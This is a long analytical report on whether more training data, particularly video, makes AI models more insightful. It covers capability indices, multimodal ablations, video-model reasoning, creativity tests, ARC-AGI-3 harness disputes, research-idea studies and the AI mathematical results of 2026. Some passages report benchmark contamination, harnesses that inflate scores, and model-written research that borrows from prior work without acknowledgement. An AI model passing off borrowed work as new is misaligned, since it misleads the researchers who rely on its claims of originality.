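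Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, show how hard it is to separate the effect of more data from the effects of other changes. Guessing gives 25 per cent. GPT-3 scored about 44 per cent and DeepMind's Gopher 60 per cent. Both learned from 300 billion tokens, so Gopher's lead must have come from its larger size, better-chosen text and other improvements in training.

The smaller Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained with Gopher's compute but on nearly five times as much text, scored almost 68 per cent. This is the closest to a clean test of data on record, because DeepMind designed it as one. It shows that more text helps a lot when a model has too little for its size. Current models usually have far more text for their size than Chinchilla had, so another fivefold increase would probably help them less. Chinchilla's extra data was also all text.

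The Llama 3 family offers a different natural experiment. In 2024, Meta released eight text-only versions within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* assumes that Meta's methods hardly changed in that time and fits a trend of test scores against pretraining compute. It then uses the trend to predict how much better GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, given ten times the pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted.

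That is decent evidence against the view that pretraining had stopped working by 2025. But it is only weak evidence about the effect of more data, because Meta trained the 8-billion, 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions on about 15 trillion tokens each, and most of the extra compute in the trend went into larger models. Applying Meta's trend to OpenAI's models also assumes that the two companies get similar returns from compute.

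### Why index points are not multiples

A single exam soon stops being useful for comparing models, because the best models all approach full marks. Epoch AI therefore calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 41 tests of varying difficulty. A model that does well on the harder tests gets a higher score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5 has a score of 150, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has 130.

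It is tempting to divide one number by another and conclude that Astra is 11 per cent better than GPT-5, or to set a rise of 16 points against the growth in compute. Neither calculation means anything. The index comes from a formula that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, given by its index value. D is the test's difficulty, and α is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. When C equals D, the model should score 50 per cent. Only the difference between C and D enters the formula, so Epoch could subtract 129 from every capability and difficulty value without changing any predictions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's value would fall from 130 to 1 and GPT-5's from 150 to 21, so the ratio of two index values doesn't measure how many times better one model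 is than another.

Epoch AI illustrates the slopes with two tests that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML asks models to write machine-learning programs for unusual data, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract puzzles with coloured grids. The table adds the scores that the formula predicts for three of the models above from their index values.

| Index value | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
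|---|---|---|
| 130 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 23% | 4% |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 (GPT-5) | 59% | 72% |
| 166 (GPT-6 Astra) | 84% | 99% |

GPT-5 is 20 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its score should be 2.6 times as high on WeirdML and 19 times as high on ARC-AGI. From there, neither score can double, however much models improve.

Gains on the index can also be converted into task length. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of *time horizon*, a measure from the research organization METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the relation still held, the 36 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Astra would mean tasks about 150 times as long. But a model that can complete a 150-hour programming job isn't necessarily 150 times as insightful as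 one that can complete a one-hour job.

Even the spacing between models depends on the formula's assumption that every test follows the same S-shaped curve. A different curve could fit the scores about as well while moving some models closer together. Developers can also train for particular tests, which raises the index without a matching rise in general ability. A single index also doesn't show differences between fields. Lee gives Astra 170 on an index for mathematics, the highest value so far, but only 164 on one for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167.

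The index is still useful for ranking models and for judging whether progress has sped up. Epoch calculates it only from test scores, without using a model's compute or release date. It can therefore show that Astra is more capable than GPT-5, but not how many of the 16 points came from more data.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Between releases, a developer typically changes the model's size, the selection of its training data, the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training and how long the model thinks before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the new model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" and doesn't report how much each contributed to the improvement.

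Thinking time alone has a considerable effect. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ran Astra at five levels of effort. Astra's score on the company's index rose from 43 at the lowest level to 57 at the highest. It was the same model each time, with the same training data.

GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, although Epoch AI thinks it very likely took less compute to train. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the larger pretraining effort, in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4.5 correctly answered about 71 per cent of the graduate science questions in GPQA Diamond, and GPT-5 about 86 per cent with reasoning enabled.

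Epoch attributes this to OpenAI moving its effort to *post-training*, which follows pretraining and includes reinforcement learning. Developers used to use about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found methods for training models to reason at length, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Because post-training used so little compute, tripling it added little to the total.

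In Epoch's hypothetical example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a developer could match its performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training, saving about 90% of the total cost. Epoch estimated the saving from limited data and warns that it varies from test to test.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch suggests that it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive with a large model. It also requires designing good practice tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were doing better at coding, and the public had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. So GPT-5 was probably the best model that OpenAI could finish by August 2025, and its success doesn't show that a larger pretraining run would have been useless.

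The comparison has other weak points. Epoch's estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included. A developer can also use a large model to write training text for a small one, and it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count towards the small one's.

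Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would return to using more training compute, because post-training would soon take up too much of the budget to keep tripling at little extra cost. That seems to have been right. Astra used four or five times as much compute as GPT-4.5, assuming GPT-4.5 used about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, ten times as many as GPT-4.

A model can improve a great deal without more pretraining data of any kind, which is the main lesson for the claim about video. Large gains have also occurred while training sets grew, and some of those gains came from text. None can be credited to multimodal data on this evidence, because OpenAI has not published how many images or hours of video went into GPT-4.5, GPT-5 or Astra. The record of releases therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim that video made Astra better at mathematics.

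### Families with and without vision

A fairer comparison is between models from the same family, some of which take images and some of which don't. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in 2025, come in both forms. Alibaba trained the text-only versions on 36 trillion tokens. To make the vision version, Qwen3-VL, it trained its language models further on roughly 2 trillion tokens that included images and video.

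Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) states that the vision models match or surpass their text-only counterparts on several written tests. But when the largest versions were compared without extended thinking, the vision model scored about 4 points higher on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and about 3 points lower on graduate science questions. Alibaba gave Qwen3-VL more training of every sort, including new post-training, so the improvement in mathematics may have nothing to do with pictures.

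The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), which describes an Alibaba model that handles text, images, sound and video, includes a stricter comparison. Alibaba trained a text-only model and an omni model of the same size, with closely matched text data and training settings. Their MMLU scores differed by less than half a point. The report concludes that adding images and sound neither harmed nor measurably improved language ability, while text clearly helped with images and sound. Meta and its university partners found the same asymmetry in their from-scratch experiments, which makes Alibaba's finding more credible, even though the company was reporting on its own product and had reason to prefer a more flattering result.

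The Chinese company Moonshot AI reports a more encouraging effect in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). It first tested when to introduce images by training three models with the same total amount of visual data. One had 10 per cent visual data throughout training, another had 20 per cent from the halfway point, and a third had 50 per cent for the last fifth. The model that had images from the start generally did best, on written tests as well as visual ones, though mostly by only a few points. That favours native multimodal training over adding vision at the end. But every model was trained on images, so the test can't show whether any of them was better at language than a text-only model would have been.

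In its second test, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train the model on visual tasks with checkable answers, such as counting objects and reading charts, and then gave it written tests. The model's score rose from 84.7 to 86.4 per cent on MMLU-Pro and from 84.3 to 86.4 per cent on GPQA Diamond. This is one of the few reports of visual training improving written answers in a large, modern model. But the gain on GPQA Diamond is only about four questions. The report compares the model before and after the visual training, without testing the effect of the same amount of practice on written problems. Learning to count carefully in a picture may teach a model to check its work, but written exercises can teach that too.

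### Video models that solve puzzles

If video contains lessons that text leaves out, the first place to look for them is in models trained mainly on video, which also have the most data. Parekh cites Nvidia's figures for Cosmos, a family of models that predict video for use in robotics and self-driving cars. Nvidia trained them on 20 million hours of footage, which it counted as about 9 quadrillion tokens, 300 times as many as in a 30-trillion-token text corpus.

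By token count, Nvidia passed the hundredfold mark with Cosmos in January 2025, but that count depends heavily on the method used. It works out to 125,000 tokens for each second of video. At one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame, the same footage would come to only 18 trillion tokens. Nvidia did not build Cosmos to answer questions or propose ideas, so the lack of any known discovery by it is weak evidence that more data fails to produce insight. Cosmos does show that training on a very large number of video tokens can produce a useful simulator that people would not call a thinker.

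*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) makes the strongest case for reasoning in a video model. The team tested Veo 3, which turns a picture and a written instruction into a short video, on tasks Google had not specifically trained it for. In one task, they gave it a picture of a maze with a red dot at the entrance and asked for a video in which the dot moves to the exit without crossing a wall. They generated 18,384 videos, covering 62 kinds of task in a first survey and seven in a more careful one.

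The video model Veo 3 could often outline objects, remove blur, complete a symmetrical pattern or show how a tool would be used. Given ten attempts at each maze on a five-by-five grid, it solved 78 per cent of the mazes at least once, compared with 14 per cent for the previous version, Veo 2. Wiedemer and colleagues call this "chain-of-frames" reasoning, because the model works through a problem frame by frame, as a language model does in written steps. They expect video models to become general tools for vision, as language models did for text.

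This result is the best available support for the idea that training on video can produce abilities nobody aimed for. But the scoring is generous, because a user who gets ten videos and no answer key has to find the correct one alone. The model's success rate on a single attempt matters more in practice. Google's service also rewrites each instruction with a language model before passing it to the video model, so some of the reasoning might come from the language model. To test this, the team gave pictures of mazes and a few other puzzles to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that accepts images, and found that it couldn't solve them reliably by itself. The language model is therefore an unlikely explanation for the maze results, but it remains a possible one for puzzles that can be put into words. Google has not published what changed between Veo 2 and Veo 3, so nobody outside the company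 can tell whether more footage caused the improvement.

Guo and colleagues (2025) followed up with a broader set of problems in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* Veo 3 kept scenes consistent over short periods and picked out details well, but it did badly on problems that required a long chain of causes, exact geometry or abstract logic. A video could look plausible at every moment and still show the wrong answer. The team concluded that such models aren't yet reliable reasoners by themselves, although they might be useful alongside a model that plans in words.

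Neither study had access to Veo's training data, so neither could rule out that the model had seen many similar puzzles. Kang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* by making the data themselves. They trained video models on simulated videos of simple shapes moving and colliding under known physical laws, then had the models generate videos with speeds or sizes outside the training range. Predictions were almost perfect within that range and improved with more data, but they were poor outside it, and neither a larger model nor more videos of the same kind fixed this.

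When the models made errors, they seemed to copy the most similar training film rather than apply a law of motion. Colour counted most towards similarity, followed by size, speed and then shape. A greater variety of combinations in the training data did help. A model trained on more kinds of objects interacting made far fewer impossible films when given a new arrangement of familiar parts.

These were small models in an artificial world, and Veo 3 was trained on far more varied data. But the experiment separates the effect of more footage of familiar situations from the effect of footage of new ones, which are usually lumped together as "more video". Another million hours of street scenes would mostly make a model better at predicting street scenes, whereas footage of situations it has never encountered could extend what it can predict. Even then, the model would be recombining familiar parts.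 To find a new law of motion, it would have to succeed in the cases where Kang and colleagues' models failed.

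## Tests of insight with set tasks and expert ratings

Exam scores mostly measure knowledge and skill, so some researchers have tried to test originality more directly. They give models creativity tests that psychologists wrote for people, give them games whose rules they have to discover, or ask them to propose research projects for experts to judge.

### The word that links three others

In the Remote Associates Test, which dates from 1962, the solver sees three words and has to find a fourth that goes with each. For "fountain", "baking" and "pop", the answer is "soda". The first association for one word, such as "water" for "fountain", usually doesn't fit the other two, so the solver has to search among weaker ones. Psychologists call it insight when the answer comes to the solver suddenly. That use of the word is looser than this report's, because whoever wrote the puzzle already knew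 the answer.

*Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) found that the early chatbots GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did "surprisingly poorly" on this kind of test. Yang, Jangra and Muresan replaced the words with photographs in a version from October 2026, *CREATE*. One of their 155 puzzles shows a grasshopper, a sidecar and a screwdriver. The solver has to name each object, notice that each name has a second meaning, and see that all three second meanings are cocktails.

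Twenty-five people tried 80 of the puzzles between them. Five people tried each puzzle, with up to three attempts. Yang and colleagues gave the same 80 puzzles to 11 models, sometimes with an explanation of how such puzzles work and sometimes with the words in place of the pictures. The table shows the results for people and six of the models.

| Solver | Pictures | Pictures, with explanation | Words |
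|---|---|---|---|
| People, average | 22.8% | | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.5% | 52.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.5% | 23.8% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12.5% | 5.0% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.8% | 6.3% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 36.3% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 1.3% | 3.8% | 31.3% |

Without an explanation, only Claude Opus 5.5 beat the average person. But the average is a low bar, since four of the 25 people solved nothing, while the best solved 12 of the 16 puzzles they tried. No people were tested on the version with words, so there is no human score to compare with the 90 per cent.

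A model trained on the web may also have read the word puzzles along with their solutions, because researchers have reused the same collections for more than five decades. Yang and colleagues avoided the old collections, but they had another language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, propose the new words and answers, so every link in the test was one that a language model could already make. Claude's score of 90 per cent shows that it can find such links, but not that it can make one nobody has made before.

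The models did worse when the words were shown as photographs. In the 146 runs where a model correctly named all three words from the photographs, it found the answer 26 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent when the models were given the same words as text. Their wrong answers were often literal descriptions of the photographs, such as "spiral" for a seashell, an elbow and a wagon wheel, where the answer was "pasta". Because the pictures were used as questions, this result provides very little evidence about their value as training data. Still, a grasshopper and a screwdriver are connected because both are English names for drinks, and a model could watch any amount of footage of insects without learning that.

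### Unusual uses and unrelated words

In the Alternative Uses Task, people list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick. There are no correct answers, so judges rate the uses for originality, or a program measures how far their meaning is from the object's. Stevenson, Smal and colleagues (2022), in *Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test*, compared GPT-3 with people and thought the model would eventually catch up. In *Can AI Enhance its Creativity to Beat Humans?* (2024), judges rated models' uses above people's for originality, feasibility and validity. People did better on one measure, the variety of ideas across the whole group.

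*Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) reports that comparisons between people and models have given contradictory results, probably because their methods differ. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) used a related test, in which the participant starts from one word and produces a chain of associations. The leading models matched the average person, but the best person scored higher than the best model (0.85 versus 0.83).

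A bigger difficulty is that an unusual answer isn't necessarily a good idea. John Snow's explanation of cholera was unusual, but it mattered because it was true. The instructions in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) allowed models to give impractical, unrealistic or even silly ideas, so a model that suggested a brick as a pillow for a statue would have followed them perfectly.

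The Divergent Association Task drops usefulness altogether. The participant names ten words that are as different from each other as possible, and a program scores the first seven valid ones. It represents each word as a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are by their cosine, which is 1 for lists that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones:

distance between two words = 100 × (1 − cosine)

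The score is the average distance over all pairs of words. In an invented example with only three words, "cat" and "dog" have a cosine of 0.7, and each has a cosine of 0.1 with "algebra". The distances are 30, 90 and 90, so the score is 70. If "dog" were replaced with "thunder", and "thunder" had a cosine of 0.1 with both other words, the score would rise to 90.

Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 outscored 96 per cent of people on this test. But Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, found that no family of models they tested scored higher than nouns drawn at random from a dictionary database. The test may work for people, who don't normally choose words at random, but it can't distinguish creativity from randomness in models.

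Nakajima and colleagues therefore added a cue. The ten words must still differ from each other, but each must also relate to the cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers included "harmony", "fragmentation" and "coalition". On this test, smaller families of models often did best, while more advanced ones gave words that fitted the cue better but varied less. The team suspects that training models to give suitable answers makes their answers less varied.

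Whether scores rise with model size depends on the test. Larger models generally did better on the word version of the CREATE puzzles, though Gemma with 12 billion parameters beat Qwen with 27 billion. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* reports that models near the top of a public ranking beat those in the middle. The pattern was often reversed with Nakajima and colleagues' cue words. None of these comparisons varied only the training data, so even a clear trend would not show what more data does.

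### Games without instructions

Puzzles with new rules avoid the problem of leaked answers. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games, 110 of them private, that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A player might press a key, see a block slide until it hits a wall, notice an outline of the same shape elsewhere, and guess that the block belongs there. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

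The designers left out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge of the world would help as little as possible. They also avoided games that resembled existing ones. They considered two of their games probably too alike if one program could solve both and still be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished it. Official scores come only from private games, which the designers deliberately made different from the public ones.

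The foundation had learned this from its earlier tests, which used still grids. When it ran Gemini 3 on them, the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. The puzzle files use those numbers for those colours, but the instructions had mentioned neither the test's name nor the code. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had trained on a lot of ARC material.

Players score points for efficiency as well as success:

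score for a level = (actions by a typical successful person / actions by the model)²

If a person needs 10 actions to complete a level and the model needs 20, the model scores 25 per cent for that level. A model that needs fewer actions than the person gets a small bonus, and later levels count for more. A run stops when the model has used five times as many actions as the person, so any level it completes scores at least about 4 per cent. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent overall. In a game of five levels, the first counts for a fifteenth of the score, so a model that completed only the first level of each such game, as slowly as the rules allow, would score about 0.27 per cent.

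Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 per cent in March, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September. GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 per cent, and people argued about the gap between its two scores.

### One model, two scores

The difference lies in the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

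| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI used the 99.9 per cent score to announce that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, just as efficiently. Press coverage compared the score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between 62.7 and 7.8 per cent. The claim that Astra matched people also depends on the adapter. With it, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" in OpenAI's launch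 post. ARC Prize nevertheless says that it is not claiming Astra is AGI.

OpenAI had argued for the adapter before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning. Sol then finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. A model that loses its reasoning at every turn has a disadvantage that people don't, since they remember what they worked out two moves ago.

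There is good reason to distrust special harnesses. In the foundation's early trials, a harness that researchers had built around a few of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. The researchers had, in effect, solved the first game for the model. But the Provider Adapter contains no hints about the games, and TNW notes that any developer can use the same features. The higher score is probably the better guide to whether Astra can discover unfamiliar rules, though the lower one is better for comparing companies.

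Newer scores show the same pattern. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), published on the news site Paktechstan, reports the foundation's December results. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2 per cent, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8 per cent. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent and Gemini 97.5 per cent.

Of all the tests with set answers, this one comes closest to measuring insight. Astra worked out rules it had not been given and wrote them down in its own shorthand, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of moves. A model that only recalled old games could hardly have done that across dozens of new ones. However, the designers chose games that ordinary people can finish within about 20 minutes. Each has fixed rules and a definite way to win, whereas a scientist has no guarantee that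 a neat rule exists. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games lack the real world's open-endedness. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's next test, planned for early 2027, will aim at an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas.

More training data doesn't look like the main cause of the rise. OpenAI's data is unlikely to have grown a hundredfold in the six months between GPT-5.4 and Astra, and changing the harness added 37 points with no change in the data. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that larger pretraining runs never solved even the first ARC puzzles, and that progress began when models learned to reason at length before answering. The foundation designed those puzzles to resist pretraining, so it isn't a neutral judge. But results from small models give the argument some support. Faisal mentions one with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard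 of the second ARC test.

The same paper also contains an argument for more data. The argument is that models reason well only in fields that their training has covered and where a program can check the answers. If so, data about neglected fields would extend the range of problems they can reason about. Astra's success in games designed to need almost no background knowledge is some evidence against this view, which the foundation published before Astra existed.

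Developers could still have prepared for the test by generating thousands of similar games and training on them. The foundation tries to exclude systems built for its games, but it cannot inspect a company's training data.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Research proposals have no answer key, so experts have to judge them. For Si and colleagues' *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 researchers in natural language processing wrote their own ideas or reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as slightly less feasible than the experts' but more novel, and the difference in novelty was statistically significant.

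*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes the system as an agent that looked up papers, wrote 4,000 draft ideas for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Reviewers therefore compared a person's proposal with the best-ranked ideas from thousands of drafts. This is a fair test of what the system can produce, but a weaker test of how often the model has a good idea.

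In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, and experts rated the finished projects. The table shows how much the average ratings changed on a ten-point scale, as reported in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*.

| Rating | Model's ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
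| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the work began, reviewers expected the model's ideas to be more effective than the experts', scoring them 6.00 compared with 4.83. Afterwards, the model's ideas scored 4.13 and the experts' 4.78. The model's apparent lead disappeared once someone tried the ideas out, but the final difference isn't statistically significant, so the follow-up doesn't prove that the experts had better ideas.

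The drop in novelty ratings is the strangest result, because testing an idea doesn't make it less new. Reviewers of a finished project can see results that reviewers of a proposal have to guess, and can hold the project to a stricter standard. Some of the original novelty rating must have been a response to how the proposal was written.

These studies all concern a single system from 2024, and a current model might well keep more of its lead. They do not compare models of different sizes or with different training data, so they do not show whether ratings rise with either. The method is still the best of those described here, because it tests whether an idea is good as well as whether it sounds new.

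### Copied ideas and similar ideas

Expert ratings of novelty can be wrong because no reviewer has read everything. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for earlier work that resembled 50 model-written research documents, rather than rate the documents' novelty. The experts judged that 12 of the documents (24 per cent) paraphrased existing work or borrowed significantly from it. None of this borrowing was acknowledged, and plagiarism detectors missed it.

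Unrecognized borrowing is a particular danger when testing the effect of more data. A model trained on 100 times as much material would have 100 times as many obscure sources to borrow from, and reviewers would recognize a smaller share of them. Its novelty ratings could rise even if it were no better at coming up with new ideas.

Models also tend to have the same ideas as each other. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) summarizes a large study by Jiang and colleagues, who found that a model repeats itself on open-ended questions and that different models give very similar answers. It also cites Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' answers to standard creativity tests are much more alike than people's. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts meant to make models more original, but the solutions still clustered around digital technology.

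Rating research ideas one at a time would miss this kind of similarity. If 100 scientists ask a model for a project and all get roughly the same one, each may find it original, even though the field has gained only one idea. A better check is to compare the whole spread of models' ideas with the spread in papers by people, as *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) does.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* attributes the similarity to what companies have in common, including how they design their models, train them to predict the next token, and adjust them afterwards. More data wouldn't change any of these. If several companies added the same billions of hours of video, their models might even become more alike. A company with footage that nobody else had might get different ideas from its model, but these studies didn't test that.

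### Comparing models with and without images

None of this research appears to make the comparison that matters most here, between the ideas of two models that are identical except that one also trained on images or video. *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (2025) comes close by accident, because it covers both text-only models and models with vision, including several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with and without vision. But it scores the vision models on tasks that involve pictures, so their results can't show whether learning from pictures made them more inventive in writing.

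The closest study to a controlled comparison is *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), which examines the models' internals. Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied ten multimodal set-ups from six families, each with a matching text-only model. They gave the models two kinds of written problem. Some lent themselves to picturing a scene, as one might when working out what a folded sheet of paper looks like from behind. Others needed only rules for handling symbols.

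A model represents text as long lists of numbers. The team found a direction in those numbers associated with vision and language, and observed what happened when they removed that component while the model was answering. They conclude that multimodal models use representations that visual training created or strengthened, even when the problem contains no picture.

This is evidence that visual training changes how a model reasons about text, which the experiments on perplexity could not show. But a model may rely on visual representations without getting more answers right than its text-only counterpart. The problems also had known answers and tested spatial imagination, which is very different from coming up with a new idea in chemistry.

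A better test could use two existing models, the matched text-only and omni models that Alibaba compared on exam questions. Researchers with access to both could give them Nakajima and colleagues' cue words and have each propose research projects. Experts who didn't know which model had written which proposal could then search for earlier sources of each idea and carry out the proposals for which they found none.

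## Tests of insight by new discoveries

A model can't copy an answer that nobody has written down, so a discovery is better evidence of insight than a high score on a puzzle whose author knew the solution. Until 2026, language models had made so few discoveries that the shortage needed explaining.

### Why well-read models missed connections

Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) quotes Dwarkesh Patel asking why models that have memorized almost everything people have written had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person with such a memory would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and see a cure.

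Some discoveries can be made by connecting findings that are already in print. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson read medical papers reporting that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others reporting that blood is unusually viscous in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers. The two groups of researchers weren't citing each other. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients.

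People also overlook a lot. Mapmakers had drawn both coasts of the Atlantic for about three centuries before Alfred Wegener argued in 1912 that the continents had once fitted together. Models did no better, which is puzzling only because they hold so much more in memory than people do.

The economist Tyler Cowen joked in 2023 that models had probably made such connections and "we just haven't asked them", but by 2025 he was less sure.

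Gwern suggests in *LLM Daydreaming* that models lack two things people have. A model's parameters stay frozen after training, so it can't learn from its own thoughts, like a person with amnesia who can't form new memories. Gwern knows of nobody with that condition who produced a major new idea. Models also think only when given a task, whereas people keep thinking in the background and sometimes have an idea about something they haven't considered for years.

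Gwern proposes imitating this with a loop. A program picks two facts at random from a store and asks a model for a non-obvious connection between them. A second model judges the result, and good ideas go back into the store, where they can combine with others. The loop relies on good ideas being easier to recognize than to produce. Gwern offers it as an example of a possible answer, without claiming that brains work this way.

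Almost all pairs would yield no useful idea. Gwern guesses that the search could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to use, and doubts that many users would pay that for an occasional idea. Extra data would also make the search longer. Since n facts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, a million facts form about 500 billion pairs, and 1,000 times as many facts form about a million times as many pairs. Some of the new pairs would be worth finding, but the model would need to be much better at selecting which pairs to examine.

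Another explanation is that nothing in training rewards such connections. Pretraining rewards predicting the next word, and reinforcement learning rewards success at the given task. Neither encourages a model to mention fish when asked about cold fingers. More data of any kind would not change these rewards.

Models may also fail to recall a fact when it becomes relevant to another topic. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. More data might well help, since a model trained on a fact in many contexts has more ways to recall it. But for Swanson's discovery, the useful extra data would have been more writing about blood, and film seems unlikely to have helped.

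### What models discovered in 2026

In mathematics, Patel's premise is now out of date. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had sent the proof privately to mathematicians, nine of whom wrote a companion paper, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. Ten more results from OpenAI followed in August.

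Part of the obstacle seems to have been that nobody had asked a model to try. After the August announcement, users reported that two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable, could prove one of the ten results in an ordinary chat. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, concludes that posing the right question is often the main barrier. But those users had the advantage of already knowing that a model could solve the problem.

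An earlier announcement shows why such claims need checking. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. Retrieving forgotten proofs is useful to mathematicians, but it isn't a new discovery.

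The later results were new, but Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* objects that OpenAI didn't disclose how many problems it failed to solve. Ten solutions from 20 attempts would be a very different result from ten solutions from 20,000.

### Sixty-eight open problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses a list of problems fixed in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially difficult and interesting. A human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

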